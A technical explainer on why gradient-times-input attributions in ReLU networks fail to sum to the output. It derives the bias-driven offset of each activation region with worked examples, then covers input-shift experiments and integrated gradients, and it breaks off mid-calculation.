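# Bias terms and the incompleteness of gradient-times-input in ReLU networks

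## ReLU networks, their linear regions and gradient-times-input

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and each pixel gets a score, usually shown in a heatmap over the picture. Gradient-times-input, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Many researchers want the scores to add up to the output, so that they account for all of it. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores is generally higher or lower than the output. The difference comes entirely from the networks' biases, which are constants that the units add to their weighted inputs.

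### Layers, gates and activation regions

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input y by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b, which gives Wy + b. Each entry of the result is the pre-activation of one unit. The layer then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), to each pre-activation z, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) gives this definition, except that the last layer has weights and biases but no ReLU, as is standard in the field. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that convolutional layers and average pooling fit the same form because both amount to multiplying by a matrix.

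The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Attribution work on ReLU networks usually explains a logit rather than a probability. When a classifier is nearly certain, its probability is close to 1 and the gradient of that probability is close to zero, even though the decision is clearest there. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, attributes the preference for logits to this problem. The softmax is also curved, so the exact sums that follow would not hold for probabilities. From here on, f(x) is a single logit, or the output of a single-output network, at the input x = (x_1, …, x_d).

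At any given input, a ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or 0. This multiplier is the unit's gate, and the unit is active when its gate is 1. For example, a unit with pre-activation 4 has gate 1 and outputs 4, while a unit with pre-activation −4 has gate 0 and outputs 0.

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and, for now, no biases. The first unit computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2), the second computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2), and the output is twice the first plus three times the second. At the input (3, 1), the pre-activations are 4 and 2, so both units are active and the output is 2·4 + 3·2 = 14. At (1, 3), the pre-activations are 4 and −2, so the second gate is 0 and the output is 2·4 = 8.

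An activation region is a set of inputs on which the same units are active. In the tiny network, the lines x_1 + x_2 = 0 and x_1 = x_2 divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of the two gates. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that every activation region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The borders are flat in a network with a single hidden layer, like this one. In deeper networks, a later unit's border can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's border. Even small networks have many regions. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions that a two-dimensional slice of the input space passes through. The count started at roughly half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for three layers of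 20 units, and changed little during training.

Inside one activation region the gates are constant, so the network's only nonlinear step disappears. Each layer's weights and biases form an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). Multiplying its output by fixed zeros and ones keeps it affine, and composing affine maps gives another affine map. The whole network therefore computes f(x) = J·x + c throughout the region, for some fixed J and c. This is the local affine map, and c is its offset. Armenta (2026) states in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that a description of this kind holds around almost every input. The exceptions lie on the borders between regions, where some pre-activation is exactly zero.

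Authors commonly call the network "linear" on each region when they mean affine, which makes the constant c easy to forget. They also use "linear region" and "activation region" interchangeably, although the two can differ. Hanin and Rolnick define a linear region as a connected part of the input space on which the gradient is continuous, and one such region can contain several activation regions. For instance, where all the ReLUs in one layer output zero, the gates in earlier layers do not affect the output, so activation regions that differ only in those gates can belong to the same linear region.

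The J in the local affine map is the gradient of f: the list of its partial derivatives ∂f/∂x_i, each of which measures how fast f changes when x_i changes and the other inputs stay put. For a network with two hidden layers it is the matrix product

J = W_3 G_2 W_2 G_1 W_1,

where W_1, W_2 and W_3 are the weight matrices and G_1 and G_2 are diagonal matrices that hold the gates of the two hidden layers. Ordinary deep learning software computes J with one backward pass through the network. For the tiny network, the region around (3, 1) has the gradient 2·(1, 1) + 3·(1, −1) = (5, −1), and the region around (1, 3), where only the first unit is active, has the gradient (2, 2). The biases are missing from the product. They can affect J only by helping to decide which gates are 1.

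### Attribution and gradient-times-input

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define the goal of an attribution method as finding the contribution of each input feature to one chosen output. But with d inputs there are d unknown scores and only one output for them to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit, as Wang and colleagues observe. Researchers therefore narrow the choice by requiring further properties, or by starting from a model in which the answer looks obvious.

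Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who debug linear models routinely look at each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. Ancona and colleagues illustrate why both factors matter with a model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar would return far more in the second investment. But if someone had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the products would be $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final $115,000 would come from the first. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on explaining language models, uses "sensitivity" for what gradients measure and "saliency" for what gradient-times-input measures.

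A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but at any one input its gradient plays their part. Gradient-times-input accordingly gives input i the score

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

At (3, 1) the tiny network's scores are 3·5 = 15 and 1·(−1) = −1. At (1, 3) they are 2 and 6. For a colour image, researchers usually add the scores of a pixel's red, green and blue values. For text, where a vector of numbers (an embedding) represents each word, they add the scores of the vector's entries.

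The usual source for gradient-times-input is Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), who included it in *Not Just A Black Box* mainly as a benchmark for their own method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input. They noted that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves saliency maps, and they interpreted the product as a first-order Taylor approximation of how much the output would drop if that input were set to zero. They also showed that an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, reduces to gradient-times-input when all activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms.

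In one test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On the sequence they display, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient-times-input missed GATA. They argued that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation would give similar results if all biases and reference inputs were zero, and that DeepLIFT does better because biases often are not zero in practice. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few displayed examples, and they did not test it by removing the biases. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the weakness of gradient methods to inactive units, through which no gradient flows.

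The product itself is a little older. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) ranked sentences in film reviews by a score that involves the dot product of a gradient and an embedding. *The elephant in the interpretability room* credits them with the method. However, they used the gradient of a training loss computed against a deliberately wrong label, so their scores do not divide up a logit.

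### Two senses of completeness

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the right total. The literature has two right totals in circulation. Grabska-Barwińska asks the scores to sum to the output itself:

Σ a_i = f(x).

Sundararajan and colleagues ask them to sum to a difference,

Σ a_i = f(x) − f(x′),

where x′ is a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image from which the method measures change. The two totals agree only if the baseline's output is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero for that very reason, since one can then read the scores as shares of the output.

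Many texts switch between the two requirements. Wang and colleagues give both equations in a single definition, joined by "or". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define completeness as a sum to the difference, yet they also say that layer-wise relevance propagation satisfies it because its scores sum to f(x). Summing to the output at every input is the stronger requirement. Grabska-Barwińska points out that if scores meet it, subtracting the baseline's scores from those of x, one by one, gives scores that sum to the difference. The reverse is not guaranteed. Armenta warns that "completeness" is also used for scores that determine the network's local function and not only its value, but here it always refers to a sum.

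Sarpong and Commey also state that gradient-times-input satisfies completeness only when f is linear. The tiny network shows that this condition is too strict. Its output bends along two lines, so it is not linear, yet its scores sum to its output at both (3, 1), where 15 − 1 = 14, and (1, 3), where 2 + 6 = 8. Because its output at (0, 0) is zero, the scores are also complete relative to a zero baseline. Grabska-Barwińska states the general result that in any ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input scores sum to the output. The constants that a network adds break this equality, even in a model with no ReLUs.

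### A linear model with an intercept

For f(x) = 3x + 2 at x = 4, the derivative is 3, so gradient-times-input gives x a score of 3·4 = 12, but the output is 14. The missing 2 is the intercept, the linear model's only bias term. It doesn't belong to any input, because the model adds it whatever the value of x. With two inputs, as in f(x) = 3x_1 + 5x_2 + 2, one could split the intercept equally between them or in proportion to their scores, but nothing in the model justifies choosing one split over another.

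Whether the score of 12 is complete depends on the definition. It does not equal the output, 14, but it does equal the change in output from a baseline of zero, since f(4) − f(0) = 14 − 2 = 12. The claim that gradient-times-input is complete for linear models therefore depends on whether the models have intercepts and, if they do, which of these two totals the scores are supposed to match.

In practice hardly anyone worries about the intercept of 2, and for a linear model this is reasonable. At x = −1 the score is −3 and the output is −1. At x = 100 the score is 300 and the output is 302. The gap is 2 for every input, so one can report it once, next to the model. It also cancels when comparing two inputs, so the intercept doesn't help explain why the model rated one higher than the other. For example, the outputs at 100 and 4 differ by 302 − 14 = 288, and the scores differ by the same amount,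 300 − 12 = 288.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that omitting the bias "seems harmless" in a linear model but is not harmless in a neural network, where every unit has its own bias and the biases do not collapse into one constant. Two photographs of the same dog, for example, may well lie in different activation regions, and the offset generally changes from one region to another. When it does, subtracting one photograph's output from the other's no longer cancels the offset, so part of the reason the network rated one photograph higher appears on neither heatmap.

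## How gated biases give each region its own offset

The offset c is a weighted sum of the network's biases, in which each bias is multiplied by the gates and weights between it and the output. An inactive unit's bias adds nothing, and an active unit's bias may reach the output several times larger or with the opposite sign. Because the gates differ between activation regions, the same biases can add up to a different constant in each region.

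### Deriving the local affine map

Consider a network with two hidden layers, at an input x where no pre-activation is exactly zero. The first hidden layer computes W_1x + b_1 and multiplies the result by its gates:

h_1 = G_1(W_1x + b_1) = G_1W_1x + G_1b_1.

The second hidden layer does the same to h_1:

h_2 = G_2(W_2h_1 + b_2) = G_2W_2G_1W_1x + G_2W_2G_1b_1 + G_2b_2.

The output layer has no gates, so f(x) = W_3h_2 + b_3. Substituting h_2 gives a matrix product times x, which is J·x with J = W_3G_2W_2G_1W_1 as before, plus three terms without x. Those three terms are the offset:

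c = b_3 + W_3G_2b_2 + W_3G_2W_2G_1b_1.

The output bias b_3 reaches the output unchanged. The second layer's biases pass through one set of gates, and the first layer's biases pass through two. Each additional hidden layer would add another such term.

This derivation is standard. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, present it first without biases and then with them. Sudjianto and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, state the result as a theorem with a closed formula for each activation region, which lets them rewrite a trained network as a finite list of affine models. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, extend the idea to convolutional and graph networks. Their notation labels both the weights and the constant of each local model with the activation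 pattern, which makes clear that the constant belongs to one region only. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) likewise pairs each region's Jacobian with its own bias. However, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) observe in *Bias Also Matters* that attribution methods usually overlook the constant.

Multiplying out the matrices in the formula gives the output as a sum over paths, the form used in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024). A path runs through one unit in each layer, and a bias contributes one term for every path from its own unit to the output. The term is the bias times all the weights and gates along the path, so a single inactive unit on the path removes it. Armenta uses path sums to cover networks whose connections skip layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, can also be included because max(p,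 q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

### A worked network

The following network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output:

z_1 = x_1 + x_2 − 1 and z_2 = x_1 − x_2 + 2,

a_1 = ReLU(z_1) and a_2 = ReLU(z_2),

u = ReLU(a_1 + 2a_2 − 3) and v = ReLU(−a_1 + a_2 + 1),

f = 3u − v + 1.

Its biases are −1, 2, −3, 1 and 1, which happen to add up to zero.

At the input (2, 1), z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 3, so u = 5, v = 2 and the output is 15 − 2 + 1 = 14. All four hidden units are active, so one can drop the ReLUs and substitute. This gives u = 3x_1 − x_2 and v = 4 − 2x_2, and therefore

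f = 9x_1 − x_2 − 3.

The gradient is (9, −1), so the gradient-times-input scores are 9·2 = 18 and −1·1 = −1. They sum to 17, which is 3 more than the output, so the offset is −3.

At (0.2, 0.5), z_1 is −0.3, so a_1 is inactive, while the other three units are still active. Now u = 2x_1 − 2x_2 + 1 and v = x_1 − x_2 + 3, which gives

f = 5x_1 − 5x_2 + 1.

The output is −0.5. The scores are 1 and −2.5, which sum to −1.5, and this time the offset is +1.

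In the formula for c, the product W_3G_2W_2 is (4, 5) at both inputs, so raising a_1 by 1 raises the output by 4 (3 through u and 1 through v), and raising a_2 by 1 raises it by 5. At (2, 1), the first layer's biases therefore add 4·(−1) + 5·2 = 6. The second layer's biases add 3·(−3) − 1·1 = −10 and the output bias adds 1, for a total offset of −3. At (0.2, 0.5), the gate of a_1 is 0, which removes the term 4·(−1) = −4. The other terms are unchanged, so the offset is 1.

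The offset therefore does not cancel between these two inputs. Their outputs differ by 14.5, but their sums of scores differ by 18.5. The offset cancels between (2, 1) and (3, 1) because they have the same active units, so the output and the sum of scores both rise by 9.

Other combinations of gates give still other affine maps:

| Input | Inactive units | Local affine map | Scores | Sum of scores | Output |
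|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | none | 9x_1 − x_2 − 3 | 18, −1 | 17 | 14 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | a_1 | 5x_1 − 5x_2 + 1 | 1, −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| (0.4, 1.6) | u | 2x_2 − 3 | 0, 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| (2, 3) | v | 9x_1 − 3x_2 + 1 | 18, −9 | 9 | 10 |
| (0, 0.9) | a_1 and u | −x_1 + x_2 − 2 | 0, 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

At (0, 0.9), the scores sum to a positive number, but the output is negative. If the sign of the output decided the class, the sign of the sum would give the wrong class.

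The same thing happens in Lim and colleagues' small example network, which assigns an input to the positive class when its output is above zero. At the input (1, 4), all of the hidden units are active and the network computes −2x_1 + 5, so the output is 3. The gradient-times-input scores are −2 and 0. Neither score is positive, so the positive classification comes from the offset of 5. Lim and colleagues focus instead on two paths through the network that favour opposite classes at this input. The local affine map adds these paths together, so Lim and colleagues propose explaining the decision with the path that supports it.

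### The two jobs of a bias

A hidden unit's bias adds to the offset of the regions where the unit is active, and it also helps to determine where the borders between regions lie. In the worked network, a_1 switches on along the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 because its bias is −1. A bias of −4 would move the line to x_1 + x_2 = 4.

Changing the bias of a_1 while keeping the input at (2, 1) separates the two effects. If the bias goes from −1 to −1.5, the border moves closer to the input but does not reach it. The gates and the gradient stay the same, so the scores still sum to 17, and the output falls from 14 to 12 because the offset falls from −3 to −5. If the bias goes to −4 instead, the border passes over the input and a_1 switches off. The gradient becomes (5, −5), the scores become 10 and −5, the offset becomes +1 and the output becomes 6. The bias of −4 adds nothing to the offset because a_1 is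 inactive, so it affects the output only by keeping a_1 off.

Gradient-times-input therefore reflects a bias only through the gates. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with the network f(x) = w_1·ReLU(w_0x + b_0) + b_1. When w_0x + b_0 is not close to zero, a small change in b_0 does not change the gradient. No change in b_1, however large, affects the gradient, because no gate depends on the output bias.

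*Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a network with one hidden layer. Its weights stay at their random starting values, and training changes only the hidden units' biases. Training can therefore shift each unit's border but not rotate it, since the weights fix its direction. The gradient at an input is a sum of fixed terms, one for each active unit, so training can change it only by switching units on or off at that input.

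### At the border between two regions

On the line x_1 + x_2 = 1, the pre-activation of a_1 is zero, so the unit outputs zero whether its gate is 0 or 1. The affine maps on the two sides therefore agree there, and the output is continuous. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, 9x_1 − x_2 − 3 and 5x_1 − 5x_2 + 1 both equal 1.

The sum of the scores is not. Just below the line near (0.5, 0.5), the scores sum to about 0 and the offset is 1. Just above it, they sum to about 4 and the offset is −3. An arbitrarily small step across the line thus moves 4 units of output from the offset to the inputs, while the output itself barely changes. The size of the jump follows from subtracting one sum of scores from the other:

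(9x_1 − x_2) − (5x_1 − 5x_2) = 4(x_1 + x_2),

which equals 4 everywhere on the line. This calculation assumes that u and v are both active, which on this line requires x_1 to be above 0.25. Below 0.25, u is inactive and a_1 affects the output only through v, so the jump is 1. The same bias can cause jumps of different sizes because later gates decide how much of it gets through.

Armenta proves the general rule for a single unit that switches on as the input crosses a border. Let q·x + γ be the unit's pre-activation near the border, and let s be the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation. When the unit switches on, J changes by s·q and c changes by s·γ. Since q·x + γ = 0 on the border, the two changes cancel in the output, but the sum of the scores jumps by −s·γ. For a_1 in the worked network, s = 4 and γ = −1, which gives the jump of 4.

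The constant γ includes the unit's own bias and every earlier bias that reaches it, and these can cancel. When a_1 and a_2 are both active, the pre-activation of u is 3x_1 − x_2, because −1 + 2·2 − 3 = 0. At (0.5, 1.5) this pre-activation is zero, so the point lies on a border. The scores for x_1 and x_2 there are 4.5 and −1.5 using the gradient from the side where u is active, and 0 and 3 using the gradient from the other side. Both pairs sum to 3, and the offset is −3 on both sides. Crossing a border generally changes the offset, but the individual scores can change drastically even when the offset stays the same.

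*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) treats such jumps as a defect of gradient-times-input. Its example is one ReLU with a single input x, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. The output is zero up to x = 10 and then rises gradually. The score of x is also zero up to that point, but then it jumps to slightly more than 10, and the bias accounts for −10. The paper's reference-based method, DeepLIFT, instead gives x a score that rises gradually from zero. The jump is accurate if the score is read as the slope times x, because the slope does change from 0 to 1 at x = 10. But a reader who sees a score of 10 and no mention of the bias will believe that x contributed 10 to an output of almost nothing.

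Borders are also relevant to a practical weakness of heatmaps. Armenta cites two 2019 studies, by Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al., in which small input changes barely affected the output but substantially changed gradient-based heatmaps, including gradient-times-input.

### Why a network without biases has no offset

If every bias is zero, every term in the formula for c is zero, which proves Grabska-Barwińska's general result for bias-free networks. A second proof, without the formula, shows which property of the ReLU the result depends on.

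For any k above zero, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z). In a layer without biases, multiplying the input by k multiplies each pre-activation by k, and so multiplies each activation by k as well. Repeating this layer by layer gives

f(kx) = k·f(x) for every k > 0.

This property is positive homogeneity. Now hold x fixed and differentiate both sides with respect to k. By the chain rule, the left side gives Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivatives taken at kx. The right side gives f(x). Setting k = 1 yields

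Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x),

which is Euler's identity for homogeneous functions of degree one. The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores, so c = f(x) − J·x = 0. Srinivas and Fleuret give essentially this proof, with a first-order Taylor expansion at (1 + ε)x in place of the derivative. The argument requires a gradient at x, so it does not apply at borders where the slope changes.

In a bias-free network, scaling an input by a positive number never changes the sign of a pre-activation. The ray from the origin through x therefore stays in a single region, and the output along it is a straight line that starts at zero. For any t > 0, the output at tx is t times the sum of the scores at x.

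The result depends on the activation function as well as on the absence of biases. Both pieces of the ReLU lie on lines through the origin. Hard tanh is also piecewise linear, but it clips values at −1 and 1, so a unit with a pre-activation of 5 outputs 1 with a slope of zero. That constant 1 acts as an offset even when no layer has a bias. Armenta shows that a continuous activation function is positively homogeneous only if it consists of two straight lines that meet at the origin, as the ReLU and the leaky ReLU do.

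The converse of the result is false, since a network can have biases and no offset. Armenta gives the example

g(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

For x above 1 this is (x − 1) + 1 = x, and for x below 1 it is −(1 − x) + 1 = x. All three biases are nonzero, but they cancel on both sides of the border.

### Three ways to compute the offset

The simplest way to find the offset c is subtraction. One forward pass gives the output f(x), one backward pass gives the gradient J, and c = f(x) − J·x. At (2, 1) this is 14 − 17 = −3. Lim and colleagues get the constant this way for the early part of a network when their chosen path covers only the later layers.

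One can also compute c by running the network on an input of zeros with its gates frozen. An ordinary pass on x records the gates, and a second pass on zeros multiplies each pre-activation by its recorded gate, regardless of sign. J·x is zero in the second pass, so the output is c. With the gates from (2, 1), all of which are 1, the first layer outputs its biases, −1 and 2. The pre-activation of u is then −1 + 4 − 3 = 0, that of v is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the output is 0 − 4 + 1 = −3.

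The remaining way to compute c is to multiply each bias by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias and add the products. This works because that derivative is the factor in front of the bias in the formula for c. The backward pass that computes J can supply these derivatives too. Subtraction and frozen gates give only the total, whereas this method also shows how much each bias adds. Srinivas and Fleuret derive the identity from homogeneity instead of matrix products. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which turns the network into a bias-free one with more inputs, and then apply the result for bias-free networks.

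Running the network on zeros with its ReLUs working normally gives f(0), which generally differs from c, so this is not a fourth method. The two are easy to confuse because both equal the intercept in a linear model. In the worked network, f(0) = 1. This matches the offset at (0.2, 0.5), which lies in the same region as the origin, but not the offset of −3 at (2, 1). Along the line from the origin to (2, 1), with the whole distance counted as 1, the output rises from 1 with a slope of 5 until a_1 switches on a third of the way along, and with a slope of 17 after that. Extending the steeper line back to the origin gives the offset of −3, which is the value the local affine map would have at zero if it held that far.

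### The knowledge matrix

A classifier has one gradient and one offset for each class. Armenta studies an arrangement of them in a single table, the knowledge matrix, which has one row per class, one column per input and one extra column:

M(x) = [J·diag(x) | c],

where diag(x) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of x. The input columns hold the gradient-times-input scores and the last column holds the offsets, so each row sums to the logit of its class. The worked network has only one output and therefore one row, which is (18, −1, −3) at (2, 1) and (1, −2.5, 1) at (0.2, 0.5).

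Armenta credits earlier researchers with the matrix and its row sums, and does not claim to be the first to split the output into scores and a bias term. An input is regular if no gate changes in some neighbourhood around it. Armenta's new result is that, at a regular input, the matrix depends only on the function the network computes near that input. This is because J is the gradient of the function and c equals f(x) − J·x, so the function's values near x determine both.

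The offset therefore does not depend on how the network is written down. Reordering the units of a layer leaves it unchanged, as does doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Two networks with different architectures also have the same scores and offset at x if x is regular in both and they compute the same function near x. Their individual biases can still differ. The network g has biases of −1, 1 and 1, and a network that passes x through unchanged has none, but their offsets agree at every input except x = 1.

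At x = 1, both of g's hidden pre-activations are zero. Software usually sets their gates to 0 in this case, so the score is 0 and the offset is 1. The pass-through network has a score of 1 and an offset of 0. The score and offset sum to the correct output of 1 in both networks, but the split is reversed. Inputs where a hidden pre-activation is exactly zero are rare, because they all lie on a finite number of flat borders.

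Armenta also checked the calculations numerically. On AlexNet, an image classifier, the frozen-gate computation matched the gradient computation, which obtains the offset by subtraction, to within 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The identity based on bias derivatives held to within 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying out the gated weight matrices directly matched the frozen-gate result to within 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. These differences are rounding errors. The results agree only when the network is in evaluation mode, as at test time, because dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, otherwise gives each pass a different set of active units. With dropout left on in a trained AlexNet, the rows differed from the logits by up to 0.9 times the largest logit.

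The methods differ far more in computation time than in accuracy. Finding the offsets alone takes one extra pass with frozen gates. Building the whole matrix that way takes one pass per column, or 150,529 passes for a standard 224-by-224-pixel colour image. The gradient method takes one forward pass, plus one backward pass per class, or 1,001 passes for 1,000 classes. From partial timings on an ordinary processor, Armenta estimates about 8,475 seconds per image for the frozen-gate method and 29 seconds for the gradient method.

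## Shifted inputs, baselines and the choice of zero

The size of the offset depends on which input value counts as zero, which is often an arbitrary choice in the data format. One program may store a grey pixel as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), while another stores the same pixel as a number from −1 to 0. A network can work equally well with either format, but its gradient-times-input scores will differ.

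To see why, add a fixed list of numbers m to every input and subtract W_1m from the first layer's biases. The first layer then computes

W_1(x + m) + b_1 − W_1m = W_1x + b_1,

so every pre-activation is the same as before, and so are the gates, the output and the gradient J. But the gradient now multiplies x + m instead of x. The scores sum to J·x + J·m, and the offset becomes c − J·m.

In the worked network, m = (1, 1) changes the input from (2, 1) to (3, 2) and the first layer's biases from −1 and 2 to −3 and 2. The output is still 14 and the gradient (9, −1), but the scores change from 18 and −1 to 27 and −2. Their sum rises from 17 to 25, and the offset falls from −3 to −11.

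The amount that moves, J·m, differs between regions because J does. At (0.2, 0.5) the gradient is (5, −5), so J·m = 0 and the offset stays at 1, but the individual scores change from 1 and −2.5 to 6 and −7.5.

### The shift experiment on MNIST

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this construction to test attribution methods. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white strokes. They then made a second network for the same digits with pixel values shifted to run from −1 to 0, keeping the weights and adjusting the first-layer biases to offset the shift. The two networks give the same output for the same digit, and both are 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should therefore produce the same heatmap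 for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

The raw gradient passed, as did guided backpropagation and PatternNet, two methods that modify the backward pass, but gradient-times-input failed. In the original format, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero and only the strokes appear on the heatmap. In the shifted format, the fully white pixels are zero, so they disappear from the heatmap and the background gets nonzero scores instead.

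The results for methods that use a baseline depended on the baseline. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the input, passed with a black image and failed with an image of zeros. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which implicitly uses a baseline of zero, also failed. PatternAttribution passed because it derives its reference point from the covariance of the training data, which a constant shift does not affect. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's heatmaps over noisy copies of the input, had the same result as that method.

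The black baseline passed only because the shift was the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues defined this baseline as a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the data, so it can match a uniform shift but cannot match a patterned one. When they added a checkered box to every image, the box appeared in the heatmaps of gradient-times-input and of integrated gradients with either baseline.

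They also worked backwards from a heatmap they wanted to see. For a chosen image x and a target heatmap s, they set

m = s / J − x,

dividing pixel by pixel. The shifted image is then s / J, and multiplying it by the gradient gives exactly s. Their target was a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the cat still appeared in the heatmap of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution. The output did not change, because the offset absorbs whatever the shift adds to the scores.

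### Does a new zero ask a new question?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the test "lacks fairness" because the black baseline moves with the data and the baseline of zeros does not. An image of zeros is black in the original format and white in the shifted one. With the zero baseline, the test therefore compares the digit with a different image in each network, and there is no reason to expect the same attributions. When Tan repeated the test with a uniform shift of 0.5 and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, integrated gradients produced the same heatmap for both networks.

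*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property as an axiom called affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, the scores should not change if one shifts or stretches the input and baseline together and adjusts the model to match. Integrated gradients has this property for shifts because they change neither the difference between input and baseline nor the gradients between them. This holds for any shift m, including an image of a checkered box or a cat.

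Yet Tan reports that after a cross-shaped shift the heatmap changed even when the baseline was shifted too. Algebraically, this cannot happen if the biases and the baseline were both adjusted for the full shift, so an implementation error seems the most likely explanation. Tan instead attributes the result to a change in how uncertain the network's predictions are on uniform images. But a cross-shaped shift makes a uniform baseline non-uniform, so uniform images are the wrong ones to compare.

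Sarpong and Commey take a similar view to Tan's. They regard dependence on a baseline as correct behaviour, and as a failure only when researchers do not state their baseline or present the result as the only possible one. Gradient-times-input makes it easy to leave the baseline unstated, because its users never choose one. Ancona and colleagues point out that it implicitly uses zero, so the data format determines what the baseline represents. In Tan's own MNIST experiments, for instance, pixel values ran from −0.42 to 2.82. Zero was therefore a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white, which few people would deliberately choose as a baseline.

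The objection therefore holds against the claim that the changed heatmaps are wrong. The experiment still shows that nobody can interpret gradient-times-input scores without knowing the data format, and that anyone who controls the format can manipulate the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data first would undo the shifts they tried, but not every transformation.

### Looking for a better origin

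If the offset depends on where zero is, perhaps a better choice of zero would remove it. Moving the origin to a point x_0 means multiplying the gradient by x − x_0 instead of x. The scores then sum to J·x − J·x_0, which equals the output only if

J·x_0 + c = 0.

For a single region, it is easy to choose x_0 so that Jx_0 + c = 0, as long as J is not zero. But the same x_0 has to satisfy this in every region, each with its own J and c. In the worked network, two of the local affine maps, 9x_1 − x_2 − 3 and 5x_1 − 5x_2 + 1, are zero at (0.4, 0.6), but a third, 2x_2 − 3, equals −1.8 there. No point makes both 5x_1 − 5x_2 + 1 and −x_1 + x_2 − 2 zero, because the first is zero only where x_1 − x_2 = −0.2 and the second only where x_1 − x_2 = −2.

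Shifting the input can change only the first layer's biases. In the worked network, taking (−0.5, 1.5) as the new origin removes both of them, but the biases of −3, 1 and 1 in later layers remain. In larger networks, a shift usually can't remove even all the first-layer biases. The MNIST network of Kindermans and colleagues has 1,024 first-layer units and 784 input pixels, so removing them all would mean solving 1,024 equations in 784 unknowns.

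A less demanding goal is for the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline. Multiplying the gradient by x − x′ achieves this if the local affine map at x, extended to x′, gives the correct output there:

J·x′ + c = f(x′).

In the worked network, using (0.25, 0.75) as the baseline makes the scores sum to the change in output in four of the five regions listed earlier. Those four regions meet at that point, so their affine maps all equal the output there, −1.5. In the fifth region, where v is inactive, the map equals 1 at the baseline. At (2, 3), which lies in that region, the scores sum to 9, but the output differs from the baseline's by 11.5.

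With zero as the baseline, the condition becomes c = f(0), which usually fails outside the origin's activation region. At (2, 1), f(x) − f(0) is 14 − 1 = 13 and the gradient-times-input scores sum to 17, so subtracting f(0) widens the gap from 3 to 4. Ancona and colleagues call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" baseline, partly because networks with biases often still output values near zero when the input is all zeros. Even then, c can be large at other inputs.

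### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the gradient at the input with an average of the gradients between the baseline and the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input i the score

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where the integral runs from α = 0 at the baseline to α = 1 at the input. For a ReLU network, the integral is a weighted average of the gradients of the regions that the straight line crosses, with each weight equal to the share of the line inside that region.

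Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the worked network's gradient is (5, −5) for the first third of the line, until a_1 switches on, and (9, −1) for the rest. The scores are

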